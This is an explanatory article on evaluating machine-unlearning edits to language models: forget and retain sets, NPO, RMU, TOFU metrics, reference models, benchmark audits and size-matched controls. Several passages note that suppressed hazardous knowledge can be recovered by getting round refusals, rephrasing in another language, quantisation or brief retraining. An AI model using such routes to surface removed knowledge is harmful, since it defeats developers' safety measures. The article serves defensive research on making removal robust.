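# How to judge whether an unlearning edit has made a model forget a concept

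## What unlearning edits do and what counts as forgetting

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the program predicts the next word of its training text well. This process encodes facts, phrases and skills from that text in the weights. An unlearning edit changes the weights after training to try to remove a chosen concept or set of facts while leaving everything else alone.

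Unlearning edits usually use a forget set of examples that represent what the model should lose, and a retain set of examples that represent what it should keep. For instance, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) includes an experiment on hazardous knowledge in which the forget set consists of research papers and documents on the dangerous subjects, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The usual sign of success is a lower score on questions about the concept, but a score can also fall for reasons other than forgetting.

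### Why developers remove knowledge, and why they rarely retrain

Privacy was the first reason for unlearning. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on that data, but according to Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, that reading is still open to debate. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, report that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024 and that the company later got the decision overturned in court.

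Copyright is a second motive. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) at Microsoft made an early unlearning edit to a language model, targeting the Harry Potter novels. Safety is a third motive. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user who gets round the refusal obtains the knowledge behind it, unless that knowledge has been removed from the model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security.

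The obvious remedy is to delete the unwanted text from the training data and train the model again. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" because nobody can find and delete a single training example in a model's weights. But retraining takes a lot of computation. Llama2-7b, the fairly small model that Eldan and Russinovich edited, took more than 184,000 hours of processor time to train, while their edit took about one hour. Deletion requests may also arrive by the thousand. Some schemes reduce the computation by splitting the training data into shards and training a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion affects only one or a few of them. Lizzo and Heck (2026) point out in *Unlearning in LLMs* that such schemes are impractical for a model that is already trained and in use.

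### The main kinds of edit

Most edits consist of a short extra round of training. Training always works by pushing down a number called the loss, and here the loss has two parts:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain part keeps performance on the retain set steady, and λ sets that part's weight. The methods differ mainly in the forget part.

**Gradient ascent** raises the model's prediction error on the forget set, reversing ordinary training in a way meant to undo it. Its weakness is that it has no built-in stopping point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show with a toy classifier that an example keeps changing the weights as strongly as before even after the model has stopped predicting it. In their experiments on language models, the output soon turned to gibberish. Eldan and Russinovich give an example of how the method can damage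 ordinary language. If a character in the Harry Potter novels says "My name is Harry" and the edit penalises the last word, the model loses its understanding of the phrase "my name is" and learns little about forgetting Harry Potter.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It replaces the forget loss with

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_{\text{edited}}}{p_{\text{original}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

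where the two p's are the probabilities that the edited and the original model give to a piece of forget text, β is a positive setting, and 𝔼 means the average over the forget set. Once the edited model's probability has dropped far below the original's, the ratio is close to zero, the curve flattens and the push fades. As β approaches zero the method turns back into gradient ascent.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes RMU as retraining a few neighbouring layers until forget text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while a second loss term keeps the activations for retain text close to their original values. For forget text, the later layers then receive noise in place of the concept.

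**Direct changes to chosen weights** don't require reversed training. In task arithmetic, an engineer trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted material, takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and subtracts a multiple of that difference from the original. Other methods first estimate where the weights store the target knowledge (localisation), then alter or delete only those weights. Lizzo and Heck's method looks for the directions in weight space that serve the unwanted task, leaves alone whatever overlaps with tasks worth keeping, and removes the rest.

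Researchers still compare new methods with NPO and RMU, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*. But you can't tell much about a method's result from its name. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent, NPO and task arithmetic as attempts at removal and RMU as an attempt at suppression, then give reasons to doubt that gradient ascent removes anything. One reason is that Thaker and colleagues observed that when a prompt contains a question from the forget set beside an ordinary one, the edited model fails the ordinary question too. Ren and colleagues take this to mean that the forget material has become a trigger for bad answers, which would be unlikely if the model no longer recognised it.

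### Three meanings of "forgotten"

In the strictest sense, a model has forgotten data if it matches a model that never saw the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for this sense. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so training in the same way on D without F can yield many different models, called reference models. An edit is exact if it yields the same models with the same probabilities. It is approximate if the distance between the distributions of edited and reference models, measured on the weights or only on the behaviour, stays below a stated tolerance.

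In a weaker sense, forgetting means that the model no longer shows the knowledge when asked about it. A model can meet this standard by refusing to answer or by fluently making something up. For example, when asked who Harry Potter is after Eldan and Russinovich's edit, the model described a British actor, writer and director.

The last meaning of forgetting is that nobody can easily recover the knowledge by rephrasing the question, manipulating the model's internals or training it a little further. Testing this also requires a reference model, because any model can learn the Potter plots from the Potter books. Relearning tests therefore measure whether the edited model learns them faster than a model that never knew them.

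A model can meet one of these meanings of forgetting without meeting the other. It can match its reference perfectly and still answer the question because the same fact appeared in another document that nobody asked to remove. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could delete every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and still end up with a model that draws something like him. Conversely, a model that refuses every question on the forget set scores lower than the reference, which would have got some answers partly right from general knowledge. A forget-set score can therefore be too low. Zhang and colleagues saw this with gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors. The edited model briefly moved closer to the retrained one, then moved away as the edit continued.

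Which meaning a developer needs depends on the purpose. A request to delete particular data calls for the first, at least if the law applies to the model itself. Yoon and colleagues describe a case where only the first is enough. A company trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning without permission and must later undo the training. If the edited model refuses the original exercises but keeps the general skill it learned from them, the company still has the skill it took from the other firm.

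The second meaning is often enough for a public chatbot that must not recite a novel, and Ren and colleagues advise practitioners to ask what the deployment requires before they try for true removal. They extend this to filtering harmful knowledge, which seems right only while the developer keeps the weights and controls how people use the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) grades forgetting by the attacker it withstands. Suppression holds against someone who can only send ordinary prompts, while equivalence to a model trained from scratch without the forget set would hold even against someone who has the weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, so hazardous knowledge then requires at least the third meaning.

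### Forgetting documents and forgetting a concept

All this is simplest when the target is a list of documents. TOFU and MUSE are tests of this kind, and MUSE uses news articles and books. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with open-ended tasks such as WMDP and the Harry Potter edit, which aim to erase a body of knowledge that no list of training documents defines.

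Concepts have no natural boundaries, so someone has to make a policy decision about what forgetting one should include. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that is meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. Forgetting Stephen King could cover his life, his books, or the films that other people made from them. The training data can't settle the question, because knowledge of a concept draws on many documents that mention it only in passing. The forget set for a concept is therefore only a sample, and Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient sample can leave out records from which the model learned the same thing.

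Judging such an edit is difficult for two reasons. First, a true reference model rarely exists. Nobody has trained a copy of the model on data from a world without Paris, for example, so the judge has to use a substitute and say what it is. Second, the boundary also determines what counts as collateral damage, the loss of knowledge or ability that the edit should have spared. Li and colleagues found such damage from an edit called CUT, which pushed activations on hazardous text away from expertise. On one model, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing earns 25%. The average on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the virology and computer security scores within that average fell steeply, and Li and colleagues concluded that the edit had removed introductory knowledge they wanted to keep.

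Yoon and colleagues would call such edits suppression or editing. These stricter terms would prevent some false claims of deletion, but most of the literature calls these edits "unlearning" too. Yoon and colleagues accept the broader use as a compromise, provided that each claim of unlearning states what is guaranteed and the baseline for judging it.

### Four ways for a score to fall

Suppose someone edits a model to remove the rules of chess, and its score on a chess quiz drops by half. Any of the following could have caused the drop.

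| Outcome | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The knowledge is gone from the weights | The model guesses how a knight moves, and needs as much teaching as a model that never read about chess |
| Suppression | The knowledge is still there but no longer shows | The model answers "I don't know" in English and explains the knight's move correctly in Russian |
| Collateral damage | The edit harmed something broader | The model fails the chess quiz, and now also fails at draughts and simple sums |
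| Faulty test | The quiz does not measure the knowledge | The model describes the knight's move correctly in new words, and the marking program accepts only the old ones |

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports a real case like the Russian example, in which a model edited to remove Harry Potter correctly answered questions in Russian about Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape. The wording of a test can also make it greatly overstate forgetting. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which merely paraphrasing the questions raised edited models' scores as much as tenfold.

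A test can also credit a model with knowledge it lacks. ROUGE, a common scoring method, counts the words an answer shares with the expected one, so a model can gain points by repeating the words around a fact without knowing the fact. Dorna and colleagues tested ROUGE on 30 models that had learned a set of invented facts and 30 that had not. Its scores separated the two groups with a value of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

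The outcomes can also occur together, and one falling number cannot apportion the drop among them. A verdict on an edit has to answer three questions:

1. How much did the model forget? The drop in score needs a yardstick, namely the drop that would have brought the model level with its reference, and a check that the knowledge does not come back after a little training.
2. Would a comparable edit have done the same? If an equally large change to weights picked at random lowers the score just as far, the careful choice of weights deserves no credit.
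3. What else did the model lose? The answer has to come from tests close to the target, such as introductory virology beside bioweapons, because a broad average can hide the damage.

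## Measuring the share forgotten: tests on invented people

Researchers rarely have a true reference model for real knowledge. They got around this by inventing people, so that they would know exactly which text gave the model its information about those people.

### Why invented people allow a true reference

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. These authors stand in for a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a company to remove the article's contents from a model. In a first trial with 50 authors and a simple prompt, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". A model that had picked up the same habits from its own training data could have guessed such answers. Maini and colleagues therefore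 chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a catalogue of real books.

An experiment on TOFU starts from an existing language model. The experimenter trains one copy further on all 4,000 pairs to get the original model, and another on everything except the forget set to get the reference. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The experimenter then edits the original and compares the result with the reference. This is practical because it repeats only the short extra training. A run takes about 15 minutes with the smallest model that Dorna and colleagues supply.

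The reference is good but imperfect. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) cautions that information may have leaked through GPT-4's text, in which case even a model that never saw the forget set would already know some of it. Invented facts may also be easier to remove than real ones, because the model learned them recently and from one source.

### The scores that TOFU and its successors use

Two of TOFU's measurements are simple. One is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The other is ROUGE, the word-overlap score. The third, the truth ratio, compares wrong answers with the right one:

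$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\text{average of }P(\text{wrong answer}\mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{paraphrased correct answer}\mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}$$

Here q is the question, length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and the average is over five wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote in the same style as the correct one. The denominator uses a paraphrase of the correct answer because training inflates the probability of the exact wording it used. If the wrong answers average 0.05 and the paraphrase gets 0.50, the ratio is 0.1, and the model clearly assigns more probability to the correct answer. If the model had no information about the answer, the ratio would be near 1.

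Forget quality then compares the edited model with the reference. The experimenter computes the truth ratio of every forget question under both models and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the two sets of ratios. The test finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A high p-value means the test didn't detect a difference between the two models. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

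That threshold is generous, because failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially with few questions. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set and 400 in its largest. By the usual formula for the test, the p-value drops below 0.05 only when the gap reaches about 0.30 with 40 questions, or about 0.10 with 400. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that forgetting 1% of the authors was fairly easy and that every method tried came close to the reference after one pass through the data. Some of that ease may come from the test's low power.

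One strength of forget quality is that it falls again when an edit goes too far. This happened in the same paper's tests on Llama2-7B with the largest forget set, where some edits reached the best possible score and then fell from it.

The companion score, model utility, measures how well the model keeps what it should. It combines probability, ROUGE and truth ratio on three sets of questions: 400 about the remaining invented authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about general facts. Maini and colleagues chose these sets to be increasingly distant from the forget set. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, which is pulled toward the lowest of them. For instance, the harmonic mean of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 is about 0.25, while their ordinary average is 0.63. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) also uses a harmonic mean to combine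 forget quality with utility when choosing a method's settings, so that a ruined model and a barely edited one both score low.

Papers can use the same name for different formulas, so readers should check the formulas before comparing results. *TULIP* (2026) reports a "model utility" that is a plain average of ROUGE scores. Dorna and colleagues changed the truth ratio so that it rises with knowledge, whereas the ratio above falls.

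Dorna and colleagues also added extraction strength to TOFU. It measures how much of an answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word:

$$ES = 1-\frac{k}{|y|}$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model reproduces the remainder exactly. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model needs the first 5, extraction strength is 0.75. If it needs 18, the value is 0.10. The score is strict about wording, so a model that gives the right fact in its own words can still score low.

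### The capture fraction

None of these scores is a share. Forget quality gives a verdict on whether two models differ, and extraction strength gives a level. To find out how much of the required forgetting an edit achieved, one can combine three ordinary scores on the forget set:

$$C=\frac{\text{original score}-\text{edited score}}{\text{original score}-\text{reference score}}$$

"Capture fraction" is a working name for C, not an established term. Papers report its components under other names, usually in separate columns of a results table.

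Suppose the original model answers 80% of the forget questions, the edited model 45% and the reference 30%. The edit lowered the score by 0.35, and a drop of 0.50 would have matched the reference, so C = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, or 70% of the drop needed. This doesn't mean the edit removed 70% of the facts from the weights, because suppressing facts without removing them also lowers the score.

C is 0 for an unedited model and 1 for one that scores the same as the reference, a model that never saw the data. It is negative if the edit raised the score and above 1 if the edited model scores lower than the reference. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison of methods on TOFU, some edited models have a C far above 1. Their combined forgetting score, confusingly called a memorisation score, rises as knowledge falls. It is 0.00 for the original model and 0.31 for the reference, so dividing an edited model's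 score by 0.31 gives a rough C.

| Method | What the edit does | Forgetting score | C | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | Trains the model to answer "I don't know" | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| UNDIAL | Trains the model on its own output with the forget answers made less likely | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| SimNPO | A variant of NPO that doesn't compare with the original model | 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
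| RMU | Scrambles activations on forget text | 0.47 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| NPO | Lowers the probability of forget text with a fading push | 0.52 | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| GradDiff | Gradient ascent on the forget set, ordinary training on the retain set | 0.97 | 3.1 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

The privacy column measures how closely each model resembles the reference under membership inference, an attack that uses a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data. GradDiff overshoots by a factor of three and hardly resembles the reference. NPO also overshoots, but this is harder to notice because its utility is 0.99. The tuning didn't prevent overshooting, because Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, reasoning that a practitioner would have no reference model to tune towards. When they also left privacy out of the final ranking, GradDiff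 came first with 0.87 and the reference scored only 0.58. An edited model is supposed to match the reference, so a ranking that places it above the reference is not measuring unlearning.

C becomes unstable when the original and reference scores are close. If they are 0.80 and 0.75, the denominator is only 0.05. An edited score of 0.76 then gives C = 0.8, and a score of 0.72 gives C = 1.6. On a test of 100 questions, those two edited scores differ by only four answers. The three scores should therefore always appear beside C, with an estimate of the error in each. The reference score has an error too, because training with a different random seed would give a slightly different model.

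The same problem makes it unwise to compute C for every question and average the results. Take two questions, scored by the probability of the correct answer:

| Question | Original | Edited | Reference | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 5.0 |
| Average of the scores | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

Averaging the scores before taking the ratio gives C = 0.61. This is a fairer summary than the average of the two ratios, 2.75, which would suggest a large overshoot. Almost all of the 2.75 comes from question B, about which the original model knew hardly more than the reference did. The ratio of averages can still hide an edit that overshoots on half of the questions and leaves the other half untouched, so it helps to look at the spread of the scores too.

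If there is no reference model, replacing its score with zero or the chance floor, which is the score that guessing alone would earn, assumes that a model that never saw the data would know nothing useful about the questions. That assumption can be badly wrong. In the first example, using zero changes C from 0.70 to 0.35 / 0.80 = 0.44, and using a chance floor of 0.25 changes it to 0.35 / 0.55 = 0.64.

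### When the reference still knows the answers

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, worked with models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They drew 1,000 questions from a general benchmark, trained original models on all of them, and trained reference models on 900, leaving out 100 as the forget set. The original models answered 95% to 100% of the forget questions correctly, and the reference models still answered 77% to 85% correctly.

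On the MMBench benchmark, the LLaVA model scored 0.99 before any edit and its reference scored 0.81. An edit that lowers LLaVA's score to 0.81 has C = 1. If zero replaced the reference score, the same edit would have C = 0.18. If a chance floor of 0.25 replaced it, an edit that reduced the model to blind guessing would have C = 1, even though it lowered the score about four times as much as it should have.

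Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, prove that this is what one should expect when the deletion is random. Suppose that all the training examples are independent draws from one population P, and that someone picks the examples to delete at random, without looking at them. Let θ be the model trained on the remaining examples, ℓ(θ; Z) its loss on an example Z, and L_F(θ) its average loss on the deleted ones. Then

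$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_F(\theta)\mid\text{retained examples}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\left[\ell(\theta;Z)\right]$$

The left side is the expected loss on the deleted examples, and the right side is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same population. They are equal because θ depends only on the retained examples used in training. The deleted examples are independent of those, so they are equivalent to new examples. The same holds for accuracy, so a retrained model should do as well on the deleted questions as on any unseen test of the same kind, and a good model will get most of them right. An edit that pushes the score far below that level has moved the model away from the reference.

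Wu and colleagues also work out, to a first approximation, the direction in which deletion moves the weights. Near the original model, the change from retraining is

$$\theta_{\text{retrained}}-\theta_{\text{original}}\approx\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,H^{-1}\nabla L_F$$

where ρ is the share of the data deleted, ∇L_F is the gradient of the loss on the deleted examples, and H describes how sharply the loss on the retained examples curves in each direction. Gradient ascent follows ∇L_F alone. Without the correction by H⁻¹, it can push hard in directions where retraining would hardly move because the retained data hold the weights in place. The result is local and assumes a well-behaved loss, which large networks don't guarantee, but it gives a reason why reversed training need not lead towards the reference.

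Khan and colleagues' experiments show the overshoot. They applied six methods at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and measured each edited model's distance from its reference by adding the difference in forget accuracy to the difference in retain accuracy. For LLaVA at the lowest rate, methods with lower forget accuracy tended to be closer to the reference. At the highest rate the relationship reversed, completely on MMBench and almost completely on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. A method that trains the model on wrong answers had the lowest forget accuracy at every rate, but at the highest rate it was the farthest from the reference.

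Much of this reversal came from the 64 of 234 edited models that were so damaged they answered fewer than 70% of the retain questions. Among the other 170, models with lower forget accuracy did tend to be closer to the reference, because most of them still had higher forget accuracy than the reference. Falling forget accuracy is therefore a good sign only if the model still works and its accuracy has not dropped below the reference's.

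Someone removing a whole concept chooses the examples for their content, not at random, and tries to include everything on the subject. The retained data then hold few examples of the same kind, so Wu and colleagues' condition fails, and the reference should do much worse on the forget questions than on an ordinary test. TOFU is close to this case because it removes all 20 questions about an author together, and a model that has never read about an invented novelist has no way to know that her father was a florist.

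A low score is therefore a more reasonable target for a concept, but the target should still be above zero. A model that had never read about chess could work out some answers from general knowledge of games, and it would get some right by luck on a multiple-choice test. It is hard to say how many without the reference. A judge who has to use the chance floor should call C an estimate against an assumed reference, and should expect C to understate the forgetting if a true reference would have scored higher.

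### Testing the metrics themselves

C can be no better than the score it is calculated from. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve such scores on models whose knowledge they controlled. ROUGE's separation value of 0.79 comes from this test.

Dorna and colleagues trained 60 small models with one billion weights each, using five learning rates and two lengths of training. Half had learned the facts about 20 TOFU authors, some from the usual questions, some from paraphrased answers and some from Wikipedia-style biographies. The other half had seen similar material without the facts, such as the same questions with wrong answers or biographies of real celebrities. A good score should be higher for every model that knows the facts than for any that doesn't, whatever form the training text took. The researchers call this property faithfulness.

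Dorna and colleagues also tested robustness on roughly 400 edited models, from which they excluded those that had lost more than 20% of their utility. The first test was quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. It teaches the model nothing, so if the score jumps afterwards, the earlier low score was misleading. The second was a short round of training on the forget set. They divided the reference's gain in score by the edited model's gain and capped the result at 1. A value well below 1 means that the edited model regained its score much faster than the reference learned the material, so the knowledge had probably survived the edit.

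| Score | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantisation | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Exact memorisation is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the true tokens before them. Extraction strength did best overall and is a sensible default for C on tests like TOFU. The truth ratio, on which forget quality depends, was best at distinguishing models that had the knowledge from models that lacked it. But its low score on the relearning test shows that it often passed edited models whose knowledge came back quickly. These results come from one size of model and one set of invented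 authors, so the ranking could differ for other models or datasets.

Forget quality has another weakness, which a better summary of the same truth ratios wouldn't fix. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to train an eight-billion-weight Llama model to forget 1% of TOFU. Forget quality, which they report as a base-10 logarithm with an ideal value of 0, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. But the edited model recited the deleted answers word for word, including the titles of an author's books and the occupations of his parents. The edit had changed the probabilities of the paraphrases that forget quality uses, but not those of the original sentences. When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, forget quality fell to −31.05.

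They propose a measure called FADE that needs no chosen answer. For each question, both models generate 100 answers by ordinary random sampling. Each model then assigns a probability to every answer, including the other model's:

$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{reference}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}{p_{\text{edited}}(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{edited}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{edited}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right]$$

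The left-hand term is large when the edited model assigns low probability to the reference's answers, and the right-hand term is large when the reference assigns low probability to the edited model's answers. Both are close to zero if the models give similar answers with similar probabilities. If an edited model refuses every question about an invented author, its extraction strength would be very low, which looks like success. But the reference would have produced a plausible made-up biography, so FADE would be high because the two models' answers hardly overlap.

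By this measure, many edits that did well on forget quality left the model farther from the reference than it was before the edit. Cho and colleagues found something similar in image generators. A generator never trained on Van Gogh's style produced images in a wrong but consistent style when prompted for his. Two edited generators that almost always fooled a style classifier produced images with no consistent style.

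However, FADE can't replace C. It has no upper limit and doesn't give the share forgotten, and a high value doesn't show whether the model retains the facts or has forgotten them and now produces odd text. Calculating FADE also requires the reference model itself, while C requires only that model's score. FADE is most useful as a check on an edit with C close to 1, since two models can get the same number of questions right and behave quite differently.

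### Checking that the model had learned the targets

So far we have assumed that the original model learned the material. Khan and colleagues checked this before editing the model. They required the original to score at least 0.15 higher than its reference on the forget questions and within 0.03 of it on the retain questions.

MLLMU-Bench, a widely used set of questions about people in pictures, failed because the original model answered 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the reference 6.2%, a gap of 0.127 against a threshold of 0.15. The threshold is a choice, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark would have passed at 0.12. Their better argument is that C is calculated by dividing by this gap, so a small gap magnifies errors in accuracy. With 100 questions, an error of 0.04 in an accuracy is ordinary, and dividing it by 0.127 shifts C by about 0.3. With errors that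 large, C can only rank methods that differ enormously. Khan and colleagues also dropped one of their own combinations, the model Qwen on ScienceQA, because its gap was only 0.14.

Duplicates can also spoil the comparison. MMBench stores each question in several copies with the options in different orders, so its 4,377 rows contain only 1,175 different questions. A random split that ignored this would leave copies of about half of the forget questions in the retain set, and the model would still be trained on them.

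Khan and colleagues tested scoring programs with placebo answers. They set the program to treat a wrong option as correct and checked whether the model's score fell, as it should. One lenient program accepted any reply that contained the right letter. When the prompt left out the options, as happens in some published code, this program gave an untrained model 0.87 for the right letter and 0.84 for a wrong one, so it was mostly detecting stray letters. On properly trained models, it shrank the gap between original and reference from 0.18 to 0.04 on MMBench and to −0.01 on ScienceQA, which would make C meaningless.

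Word-overlap scores had a milder form of the same problem. On models that had memorised MLLMU-Bench's biographies, a strict check of whether the answer named the right person gave 0.622 for the original and 0.000 for the reference. A word-overlap score gave 0.452 and 0.276, because biographies of different people share many phrases. A judge who used zero instead of the reference's score would count that shared phrasing as knowledge still to be removed.

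Khan and colleagues then put bugs into their training code, one at a time. Correct code raised accuracy on the forget questions by 0.31 beyond any general improvement. When they cut the training to one pass through the data, the gain was 0.02. When they trained the model to predict the prompt as well as the answer, the gain was −0.04. Both times the program finished without an error, and someone could have gone on to "unlearn" facts the model had never learned. The required gap of 0.15 catches both bugs. Two other suspected bugs turned out to be harmless.

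Even a model that passes may have learned less than it appears to. Khan and colleagues rotated the answer options, which changed their letters but not their content. For LLaVA and the related model BakLLaVA, the gap between original and reference fell from 0.18–0.21 to 0.05–0.11. LLaVA's accuracy on MMBench fell from 0.99 to 0.88, while the reference accuracy hardly changed. These two models had mostly memorised particular questions with their options in a particular order. Qwen kept a gap of 0.15 on MMBench, so this isn't true of every model.

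An edit could reach C = 1 on the original questions by erasing only the link between a question and the letter B. Khan and colleagues therefore retrained LLaVA with the options in several orders. The gap held at 0.14 even for an order the model had never seen, which suggests that it had learned the content. Edits to this retrained model left recoverable knowledge on ScienceQA. Of the forget questions that the edited models got wrong in the usual order, they answered 25% correctly in all the other orders, compared with 6% for the reference. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%, too close to suggest hidden knowledge. The experiment used one model and one random seed.

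The audit's last safeguard is a do-nothing baseline: an edit should at least bring the model closer to the reference than the unedited model was. Of the 170 edited models that still worked, 132 were closer in forget and retain accuracy. But only 11 were closer in their activations, and none by more than 2.2%. Any edit disturbs the activations, so part of the extra distance in the other models may reflect the size of the change. Still, most of these edits reached roughly the right scores without making the model's activations more like the reference's. C alone can't detect this, because it uses only the scores.

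Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, reached the same criticism of MLLMU-Bench in a different way and built a replacement. They trained models on MLLMU-Bench and on a similar benchmark, FIUBench, and found that the models rarely produced the exact names and jobs they were later supposed to forget. MLLMU-Bench has one picture and one question per person, and FIUBench has one picture and 20 questions. Most of the questions also require the model to recognise the face before it can recall the fact. In a trial with one invented person, more questions led to better recall, although training on 180 showed signs of overfitting. Recall was best when 70% of the questions gave the person's name.

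Kwon and colleagues designed their benchmark, ReMem, around these results. Each of its 20 invented people has 100 images and 100 questions, 70 of which include the person's name, and a separate test uses new pictures and new wordings. They try to make sure that the original model learns the facts being tested, which is compatible with Khan and colleagues' practice of rejecting a test when it has not. A reference score would still make ReMem's results more useful.

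Its new Exposure score shows why. The experimenter lists all the answers of one type in the data, such as every job, and ranks them by how likely the model finds each one:

$$\text{Exposure}=\frac{\text{number of candidates}-\text{rank of the true answer}}{\text{number of candidates}-1}\times100$$

If the true job ranks first of 20, Exposure is 100, and if it ranks last, Exposure is 0. A model with no information about the people tested should average about 50 over many of them, apart from any general preference for common jobs. Kwon and colleagues treat lower as better, but an average near 0 would mean that the model still distinguishes the true job from the others and ranks it near the bottom of the list, where someone could find it. Against a reference value of 50, an edit that takes Exposure from 100 to 0 has C = 2.

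### Lost behaviour and the location of knowledge

Another number is easy to confuse with C. Before choosing which weights to edit, researchers often look at the gradient of the loss on the forget set, which shows how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions there. One can then ask what share of the gradient's energy, meaning the sum of its squared values, falls in the chosen weights:

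$$\text{energy share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}g_i^2}{\sum_{i}g_i^2}$$

where g_i is the gradient for weight i and S is the set of weights to edit. A similar share can be computed from activations. Either might be described as the fraction of a concept that an edit "captures", but both concern location. If the chosen weights hold 60% of the energy and the edit then leaves them exactly as they were, the energy share is still 60% and C is 0.

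SalUn, one of the methods in Khan and colleagues' audit, relies on this kind of choice. It updates only the half of the trainable weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. On LLaVA with MMBench, SalUn came closer to the reference than any other method at the lowest learning rate. At the highest learning rate, with the same rule for choosing weights, it pushed the score far below the reference and also damaged the answers to the retain questions.

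## Comparing with an edit of the same size: the random-region experiments

A SalUn edit selects half of the model's weights and trains them on new targets for the forget examples. If the forget score falls, the choice of weights may not be the reason, because the same training on any other half might have lowered the score just as far.

A fair control tests whether the feature credited with the forgetting is responsible for it. The control is an edit of the same size, made by the same procedure, but without that feature. For SalUn, the feature is the choice of weights, so the control runs the same training on an equal number of weights picked at random.

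### What each control tests

| Control | What it shares with the edit | What the edit shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| The same training on random weights | Objective, data and number of weights | The choice of weights mattered |
| Random noise of equal norm | The size of the change | The edit did more than disturb the model |
| The same procedure aimed at another concept | Everything except the target | The forgetting is specific to the target |

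The norm of an edit is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. A control edit aimed at another concept is especially useful when the target is broad. Suppose an edit to remove chess halves the chess score. If the same procedure aimed at bridge also halves it, the edit has damaged something that card games and board games share. Wu and colleagues recommend matching the control to the intended role of the method's distinctive component, and giving it the same number of steps and gradient calculations and the same running time as the method.

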